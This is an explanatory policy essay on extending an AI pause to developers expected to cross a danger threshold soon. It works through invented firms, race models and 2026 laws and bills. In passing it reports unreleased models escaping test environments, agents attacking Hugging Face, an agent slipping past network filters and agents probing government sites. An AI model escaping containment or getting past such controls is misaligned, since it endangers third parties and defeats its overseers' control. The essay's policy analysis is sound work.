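# Extending an AI pause to developers expected to reach the danger threshold within months

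## Why a pause might bind developers still below the threshold

An AI pause is a period in which developers stop making their most capable models more capable, by choice or on a government's order. In proposals for a compulsory pause, a regulator often names a capability that it considers too risky without better safeguards, and halts work when a company's model turns out to have it. The regulator could halt that company's competitors as well, before their models have the capability. A handful of competitors are usually doing much the same work a few months behind, and some of them will soon have a model just as dangerous. Stopping them early has only been proposed so far, and it is awkward because the regulator would be restricting companies for something it only expects them to build.

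### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build one in two broad stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a large neural network processes a vast amount of text, predicting each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next batch slightly better. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the weights as the settings that make up the model's digital "brain". Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers guard them. A large pretraining run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a company has to reserve hardware and money well ahead.

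Later training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Developers also train the model on examples of good answers and train it to refuse harmful requests.

Nobody knows quite what a model can do until its training is over. Developers can predict fairly well how the error in text prediction will fall as they add computing power, but they are much worse at predicting whether a model with a given error can, say, break into a computer network. Reinforcement learning can bring out skills that the pretrained model barely showed, and users later get more from the finished model by giving it tools or running many copies together.

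Developers can also miss what happens during a training run. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure provider, during a cybersecurity test.

The public sees the results even later, because testing takes time and safeguards may not be ready. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on two such delays. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests) improved, and it restricted its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

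A model can do harm before it is released. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In one of them, 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. A pause that covered only releases would therefore miss part of the danger. A regulator that judged developers' progress by the products on sale could also be badly wrong about who is ahead.

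### One crossing and two rivals

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented companies whose regulator has set a *threshold*, a stated level of dangerous capability that triggers a pause when crossed. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October is a real attempt to draw such a line. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone still has to translate those harms into a test that a model passes or fails. In this example, the test is whether the model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help.

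On 1 March, Alder reports that its newest model, finished two weeks earlier and still unreleased, has reached the danger threshold. The regulator checks and confirms this. This finding is the *trigger*, and it makes Alder the *leader*.

Birch's best model fails the test, but at its present pace Birch will match Alder's model in two months. A follower's *lag* is the time it needs, at its present pace, to reach the capability the leader has today, so Birch's lag is two months. Cedar's is a year. Birch is therefore a *fast follower*, a developer that forecasters expect to reach the threshold within months, but Cedar, on these numbers, is not.

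The lag measures how far Birch is behind Alder's model, which may lie some way beyond the threshold. If it does, Birch will cross the threshold in less than two months. The two-month figure also assumes that Birch carries on as before, which means completing its *planned training run* on 20 April. A planned training run is training that a developer has scheduled, budgeted for or begun but not finished. Birch's existing models are all within the rules, so anything the regulator asks of Birch has to concern that run.

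### Three possible scopes

The narrowest order binds only Alder. It is based on a test of an existing model, which is the best evidence a regulator can have, and it doesn't penalize any developer because of a guess.

A somewhat wider order binds every developer that already has an equivalent model, released or not. Otherwise, a company might have to stop only because it tested or reported first, while a rival with an equivalent model carried on. In the invented case, the wider order makes no difference on 1 March because Birch doesn't have an equivalent model yet.

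The widest order also binds developers that will probably have such a model soon. This is *forward-looking coverage*, which means binding a developer because of what forecasters expect it to build. It would apply to Birch and stop or restrict the run that ends in April.

Companies in Birch's position are common. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If one of them triggered a pause, at least one other would normally be close behind.

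Suppose the pause lasts six months. If it binds only Alder, Birch finishes its run on schedule and by May has roughly what Alder had in March. An order covering equivalent models helps, because the regulator can add Birch as soon as its new model passes the hospital test. But by then the model exists, its weights can be stolen, and Birch's staff may have been using it for weeks before the test. Until Birch is added, Alder is the only company obeying the pause, and a company that foresees this has less reason to report that its model has crossed the threshold.

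Forward-looking coverage closes that gap, but it stops Birch even though Birch has broken no rule and built nothing dangerous. Birch's run might have fallen short of expectations, as some training runs do, and then the regulator would have stopped it unnecessarily. Nobody would find out, because there would be no model to test. Cedar's position becomes uncertain too. It is comfortably far from the threshold on 1 March, at a year away, but less so if the pause goes on for a long time or Cedar buys a much larger cluster of chips.

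Whether a pause should bind Birch before it reaches the threshold depends largely on where one thinks the harm comes from. If it comes mostly from public release, the regulator can let Birch train, test the result and block the release, without needing a forecast. If a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because it may be stolen or act on its own inside the company, then each additional developer that crosses the threshold adds risk, and waiting for proof defeats the purpose of the pause. The 2026 incidents with unreleased models are evidence for the second view, but they don't settle how confident a regulator should be about Birch before stopping it.

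### The pacing debate of 2026

Until recently, all this was fairly theoretical. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown.

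A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published ideas for doing it within the United States. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Their simplest option is a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. It could be enforced by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers, which leaves none for training. They regard this as a stopgap until better rules let training resume. Such a pause would apply to all frontier companies at once, so Birch would stop on the same day as Alder and the regulator would not have to forecast Birch's next model. The regulator would still have to decide which companies belong to the frontier, and Cedar might well dispute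 that decision.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

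The September plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. The relevant step for Alder and Birch is the second, and Amodei conceded that some useful forms of that coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

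The response to the proposed slowdown was quick and mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk reacted favourably. He also questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that the company proposing the slowdown was winning the race. Parekh's two-part newsletter commentary, *AI* (2026), also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented, and Washington, in Parekh's summary, called it a hoax.

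On 30 November Amodei went further, with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's second essay, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But it proposes five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, as well as at release.
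2. Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test the models. According to Parekh, in the second part of the commentary, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release.
3. Outside evaluators would have the access of an employee inside each company, much as bank supervisors work on site at banks.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan gives the proposed wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days, against the 14 that Anthropic is trying out on itself.
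5. The government would pace the frontier, by means of capability thresholds.

OpenAI published a similar argument within hours. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that going beyond "successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards. But Parekh sees a large difference, because OpenAI's essay doesn't include a government role or a means of enforcement.

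Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who want more restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm, but considers the standard that Anthropic holds up for others to match "woefully inadequate". Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Critics on the other side allege regulatory capture, saying that leading companies want rules that suit them.

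The fifth principle comes closest to the case of Alder and Birch. Amodei considered two ways of pacing, limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and blocking dangerous models. Johnson writes that Amodei is more "enthusiastic" about the block because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The block would apply to models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the words Deutscher quotes. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted if Congress gave it the power.

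Parekh describes the framework as applying only to companies "at or near the frontier". Birch would surely qualify, but that alone wouldn't require it to stop. On these accounts, the block applies to each model separately, so Alder's crossing stops only Alder's model. Birch can continue until its own model reaches the threshold without adequate safeguards. Taken literally, that is the second scope, equivalence today, except that a developer with adequate safeguards doesn't have to stop.

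In practice, a pause may also bind developers still below the danger threshold, because it covers training as well as deployment. An agency that wants to stop a training run before it produces a dangerous model cannot wait for the finished model's test results. It has to predict from partial measurements, or from the developer's plans, whether the model will be dangerous.

A bill now before Congress avoids the problem by sorting companies on what they have already earned and spent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, gives the thresholds for its top tier as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending, which covers roughly five companies. Those companies would have to retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment. Figures like these are easy to check and can identify the companies worth watching, but a regulator could not use them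 to determine that Birch is two months from the threshold and Cedar a year.

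## What happens when only the leader stops

The regulator has little reason to stop Birch if Birch would make no progress during Alder's pause. Suppose the regulator takes the narrowest option and orders only Alder to stop, for 90 days from 1 March to 30 May. For simplicity, suppose also that Alder's model has only just reached the threshold, so Birch, which is 60 days behind Alder, is also 60 days from the threshold.

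### Ninety days

If Birch keeps its pace, it crosses the threshold on day 60 (30 April). When Alder's pause ends, Birch is 30 days past the threshold. The regulator has gained 60 days in which nobody improved on Alder's model, but its order has also let Birch, which it doesn't cover, take the industry lead.

Birch may slow down, though, if some of its progress came from studying Alder's models. If it slows by a third because Alder has stopped producing new ones, its remaining 60 days of work take 90, and it reaches the threshold on the day Alder restarts. For a pause of this length, the narrow order would then keep every developer except Alder below the threshold without stopping any of them because of a forecast.

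So a good deal depends on how much Birch learns from Alder and how quickly the benefit wears off. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for a leading and a following country. The follower advances through its own research, at a steady speed *a*, and through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. When the leader halts, the follower still has the leader's past work to absorb, but less of it remains every month. If the gap was *G* at the halt, the follower catches up after

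ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time divided by the follower's ordinary lag is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, so how much the pause lengthens the lag depends only on *u*.

If a third of Birch's progress came from Alder, *u* is 0.5, and the formula turns 60 days into 73. Birch would need the full 90 days only if 58 percent of its progress had come from Alder, which is a lot for a company with its own frontier research.

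Growth in computing power, however, shortens the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months, and a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, catches up in only 4.4 months because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. At the same growth rate, Birch would cross the danger threshold on about day 54 if it matched Alder's computing power and learned nothing from Alder.

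| Birch's progress during Alder's pause | Day Birch crosses | Days past the threshold on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and growing computing power, nothing learned from Alder | 54 | 36 |
| Same pace as before | 60 | 30 |
| A third of its progress came from Alder and fades gradually | 73 | 17 |
| Loses a third of its pace at once | 90 | 0 |

These dates are illustrative, but a 90-day order on Alder alone would keep Birch below the threshold only if Birch depended quite heavily on Alder.

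### What followers get from the leader

The most direct way to learn from a competitor's model is distillation, in which a developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills through reinforcement learning, but it requires access to the model. As long as the pause keeps Alder's dangerous model unreleased, Birch can't distill it and can only keep learning from Alder's older products.

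Methods are harder to contain because they spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, and a competitor that knows something is possible can often work out how to do it. What Alder knew on 1 March will keep spreading after Alder stops, so Birch is more likely to slow gradually than suddenly.

The lag hardly matters in a theft, because even a thief two years behind Alder would catch up that same day. A pause reduces this danger only if Alder uses the time to improve its security. Lifland and colleagues think US companies are far from able to keep out a foreign state. They also think slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead over China.

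Estimates of how much followers depend on leaders are mostly guesswork. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling US models and using US algorithms. In Gan's calibration, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, but Gan chose the inputs to match that one-year estimate, so the figure doesn't independently support it. The newsletter essay *America First* makes a similar case but says the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets" and one researcher's rough estimate. It also notes that US companies have adopted several techniques that Chinese developers pioneered.

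All of this concerns Chinese developers. A US rival such as Birch usually has many more chips than they do and probably depends less on the leader.

### When the less prepared company crosses first

By day 60, Alder has had two months to study its dangerous model and fix what it can. Birch reaches the threshold without that experience, and it has a reason to hurry because Alder can resume development in a month. The narrow order may make the next step past the threshold more dangerous than if Alder had taken it. This assumes that Birch is less careful than Alder. If Birch is more careful, or if Alder shares what it has learned, the change of leader may do no harm.

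Close races can also make every company less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams all have the same level of enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival's success and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster.

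When the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.6 gives a 60 percent chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.3 gives 30 percent. If the top two teams are tied, the winner takes no precautions. This would happen even in the most favorable case for the narrow order, in which Birch loses a third of its pace, because Alder and Birch are then exactly level on 30 May.

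The model is very simple. Teams choose their level of safety once, they can't slow down in response to each other, and the winner's AI determines the whole outcome. The model shows that there is pressure on Alder and Birch, but not how strong that pressure is.

Gan estimates an 80 percent probability of catastrophe if both countries race at full speed, taking the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The probability falls to 27 percent if both pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, and to 29 percent if only the leader does. On these figures, extending the pause to the follower barely reduces the risk. This is a serious argument against including the follower, but it relies on two assumptions. The first is that the follower takes the full 12 months to catch up, so it never gets ahead during the pause. The second is that the danger ends for everyone when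 one country completes the riskiest stretch of development. A 24-month pause by both countries cuts the probability to 7 percent under the second assumption, but only to 79 percent if each country remains dangerous until it has finished that stretch itself.

The result is quite different when companies are evenly matched. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers three such companies racing for a commercial prize. Each puts half its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one company cuts that research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the probability falls to 57 percent. If all three cut it to almost nothing, the probability falls to 6 percent. One company acting alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule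 would.

These companies keep their research at a constant level, so the calculation is about lasting restraint rather than a 90-day pause. They also learn nothing from one another, so the calculation omits the main thing that might slow Birch. Still, Birch is more like an evenly matched company than like a country that needs a year to catch up, so the case for binding it is stronger.

### Whether the follower would stop anyway

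The regulator could leave Birch alone if Birch would stop by itself once it caught up with the leader. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking companies would stop voluntarily. In their model, safety improves at a fixed speed, slower than the companies can advance their capabilities. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any time.

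In one possible outcome, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and from then on both advance only as fast as safety does. Whether this can last depends on the size of the risk and on three other quantities:

- *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of the companies' top speed.
- *α* is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability.
- *β* is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows.

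Fudenberg and Koh express the risk of racing as an equivalent constant rate. If this rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), two companies that are level will not keep to the pace of safety indefinitely. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, one of them would gain by slowing down even against a rival that always races. Between those values, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In an example from this middle range, a leader that waits for a rival that then keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn if it never waited.

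Alder would therefore want to know that Birch will stop when it catches up. The regulator could promise to extend the pause to Birch as soon as it has an equivalent model, which requires no forecast. But this analysis assumes that the risk depends only on the most capable model in the industry, so Birch adds no danger by catching up. If each dangerous model brings its own chance of theft or escape, stopping Birch once it has caught up would be too late to prevent the added risk.

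Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that keeps new models internal for a while can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Birch could likewise build a lead while a regulator waits for it to reveal an equivalent model.

Other recent models cover races between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that a front-runner and a laggard have more reason to accept a mutual pause when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when they are less certain that superintelligence is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, so its results have little bearing on a race in which one player is 60 days behind.

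Developers could also agree in advance to stop together. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme of this kind. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses some of its work. The other developers learn of the failure and also pause related research and development until adequate precautions are in place. Versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal requirement. The scheme applies to developers other than the leader, but what they pause depends on whether the work is related rather than on how far behind they are. Nobody would have to forecast when Birch will cross the danger threshold, but Cedar might have to stop some projects even though it is a year away.

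### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their own work this year. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, and later all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

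OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts at 11 days. That count seems to start when OpenAI paused a single run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development just after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. Accounts differ on the date of an earlier pause, after the Hugging Face attack. Condon puts it in July, while Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced on 18 August.

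As a precaution, Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. Parekh reports that pretraining will now start in January at the earliest, instead of November. As a further precaution, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though staff may use it for safety and security work immediately. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

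Companies don't publish their training schedules, so it is hard to establish what rivals did during OpenAI's September stop. They were under little pressure to slow down. Condon reports that President Trump said during the stop that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI.

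Even with full information, these episodes would be too short to show much. Eleven days is less than a fifth of Birch's lag, and a comparison of models released months apart could hardly detect so small a change. Six weeks is long enough to matter, as Amodei stressed, but that delay isn't over. It also covers only pretraining, so reinforcement learning on existing models can continue.

Voluntary pauses are also a selected sample, because a company that pauses voluntarily chooses when to stop and which work to stop, and it can restart if a rival gets too close. Alder could do none of this under a 90-day order. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, a leading company can survive some delay, but that doesn't show its rivals would stay behind during a longer one.

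### Followers abroad

A US regulator can order Birch to stop, but it can't order a developer in China to stop. If its order covers every US frontier company, the whole country is in Alder's position, having stopped while a foreign follower can keep training.

A 90-day US pause looks tolerable on the available estimates. These put the US lead at four to eight months, so a Chinese developer working at full pace wouldn't catch up within three months unless it stole a US model. For a longer period, the United States could slow down instead of halting. Gan calculates that a leading country stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The figure is so low because the follower in the model does little research of its own. It would rise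 sharply if Chinese developers turned out to be less dependent on US models.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Parrack's view, the main US advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, which matters more than its research lead of a few months. A leading US company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips don't speed up research in proportion, so Parrack estimates that the US company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. The United States could therefore use part of its lead for safety and security, then match China's research speed with only a fraction of its own computing power.

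More computing power also lets a country run more AI systems. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many as China. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. Parrack adds that slowing down might lose no time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

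The first of three objections Parrack lists is that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. Based on the figures in Parrack's comparison, a Chinese national pool would be larger than the leading US company's supply if that company's Chinese counterpart holds less than about 29 percent of China's computing power. US companies could respond by pooling theirs, but probably only with the government's help.

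Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail while the United States is going slowly. The size of the US advantage is already uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States and China shares of 77 and 12 percent, or about six to one, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one. The future of the controls is also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. Anthropic's post on how the competition might look in 2028 describes a scenario in which Chinese companies catch up because US policymakers left loopholes open.

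Parrack's remaining worry is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Its advantage in running AI systems partly addresses this, because that advantage would last through a period when the two countries' models were equally good. It would help less if China reached a decisive capability first and used it before the United States caught up.

This argument supports a slowdown by all the US frontier companies for as long as the advantage over China lasts. It doesn't support one by Alder alone, because Alder has no nine-to-one advantage over Birch. A longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" as leverage for a mutual deal.

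Foreign followers also give the regulator a reason to include Birch. If Chinese developers depend on US models as much as Lifland and colleagues believe, a US pause slows them by taking away new models to copy. An order on Alder alone would let Birch keep producing models for them to copy.

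## Laws that already bind firms on what they plan or are expected to do

To stop Birch's training run in March, the regulator needs a law that covers a model Birch hasn't finished. Several AI laws and proposals impose duties on companies that have only planned or begun training. The ones that took effect in the European Union and the United States only require companies to inform the government or the public, and none stops the training. Laws in other fields allow stronger action based on a forecast. European competition law can restrict a company that regulators expect to dominate its market, and US wildlife law can protect a species that scientists expect to decline.

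Birch knows its own plans, so a law can simply require it to disclose them. A law that binds Birch because of an outside forecast needs to give someone the power to make that forecast and give Birch a way to contest it.

### Duties that begin with a plan

Suppose Birch's board approved the run on 1 November and training began on 10 January. By the time the run ends on 20 April, it will have used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations developers count to measure the computing power that goes into a model.

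Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order*, 2023). These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. A company that showed it intended to develop one was therefore covered before it started. According to a summary by the law firm Brownstein, covered companies had to tell the government about "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

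The order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but didn't explain what would demonstrate an intent. A signed contract for chips would presumably count, but a chief executive's boast might not.

The Commerce Department tried to make this more precise. In September 2024 it proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Six months is a long forecast horizon, but quarterly reporting can delay notice by about three months. Birch approved its run two weeks after the October deadline, so its first notice would have been due on 15 January, when training was already under way, and its answers might not have arrived until late February.

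President Trump rescinded Order 14110, the proposal's legal basis, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), before the proposal was final. A follow-up order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, required officials to review all agency actions taken under it. Trump's order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, relies on voluntary oversight and, according to the Congressional Research Service, does not impose licensing or preclearance.

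California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a little more than an intention to train a large model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations on it. A newcomer therefore comes under the law on the first day of a large run, when it has used almost none of the computing power. If Birch has trained a model of that size before, the law already applies to it.

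California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about a new model when they deploy it and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Anthropic's framework, for instance, covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with the protection of its model weights. SB 53 does not allow California to halt a training run.

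The EU AI Act comes closest to a duty based on a forecast. It presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its "systemic risk" category if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition for high-impact capabilities is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, marks no change to this article.

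The Act allows outsiders to judge only present models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission if it suspects that a model "meets the conditions", and the Commission can then designate the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* likewise concerns models that already meet the requirements. For future models, the Act relies on the developer's own knowledge. If the panel worked out in January that Birch's run would produce a dangerous model in April, it could not use that forecast to have the model designated.

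A provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can eventually restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, but a notice under Article 52 doesn't suspend training. In its notice, the provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

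| Measure | What activates the duty | When Birch would first owe something | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developing a covered model or showing an intent to | From 1 November, if board approval shows an intent | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | A large run under way or planned within six months | 15 January | Not final when the order was rescinded |
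| California's SB 53 | Starting a run meant to use more than 10²⁶ operations | 10 January, if this is its first such run | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Knowing that a model will meet the condition | 15 November, if it sells in the EU | In force |

All four rely mainly on computing power, which Birch can calculate from its own bookings. But the size of a run, like the revenue and spending figures in the FRONTIER Act, can't distinguish Birch from Cedar, whose next run might also use more than 10²⁶ operations.

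### Bills and proposals that go beyond notice

Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would stop training outright, combining a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

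Like the AI Futures Project's pause, this one would stop Alder and Birch on the same day without requiring a forecast, and it would stop Cedar too if its systems were large enough. But the regulator couldn't tell them when they could restart, because when the pause ends depends on how quickly the government hires people and writes rules.

After the pause, the department would see plans earlier than most regulators do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the department's rules would have to require developers to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would then receive the plans for Birch's April run before training started, when a forecast would be most useful.

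The bill's permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and any one of them would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even internally. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call mentions three others: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

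Here Congress would make the forecast itself, once, for every company, by treating a trait that a system has today as a sign of what later systems may become. The regulator would not have to predict Birch's progress, but "could" is a very weak test that a great many systems would meet. Reason points out that the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. On that description, the bill would outlaw the frontier models in use now. Someone who wants all frontier work to stop may not mind, but a trait that both companies' models already have does not help a regulator tell Birch from Cedar.

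The penalties make the vagueness more serious. They run to 20 years in prison in some cases and, according to Reason, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders and Casar also threatened companies with the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline they issued before introducing the bill. A researcher at Birch would want to know precisely when an unfinished model begins to display a forbidden trait.

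Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement. A narrower bill would shorten the list of traits but would still need a test for when AI assistance with research becomes self-improvement.

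The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) would take effect much later in a model's life. It would bind developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Both dollar thresholds are a tenth of those in the FRONTIER Act. Covered companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start engaging independent evaluators.

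An agency could then fine a company for deploying a model with inadequate safeguards, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. The bar on further models is preventive in a limited way, because it could delay the release of a model that nobody has yet found dangerous. But it does not restrict training, and it applies only to a company that has itself committed a violation, so Alder's test result would not affect Birch.

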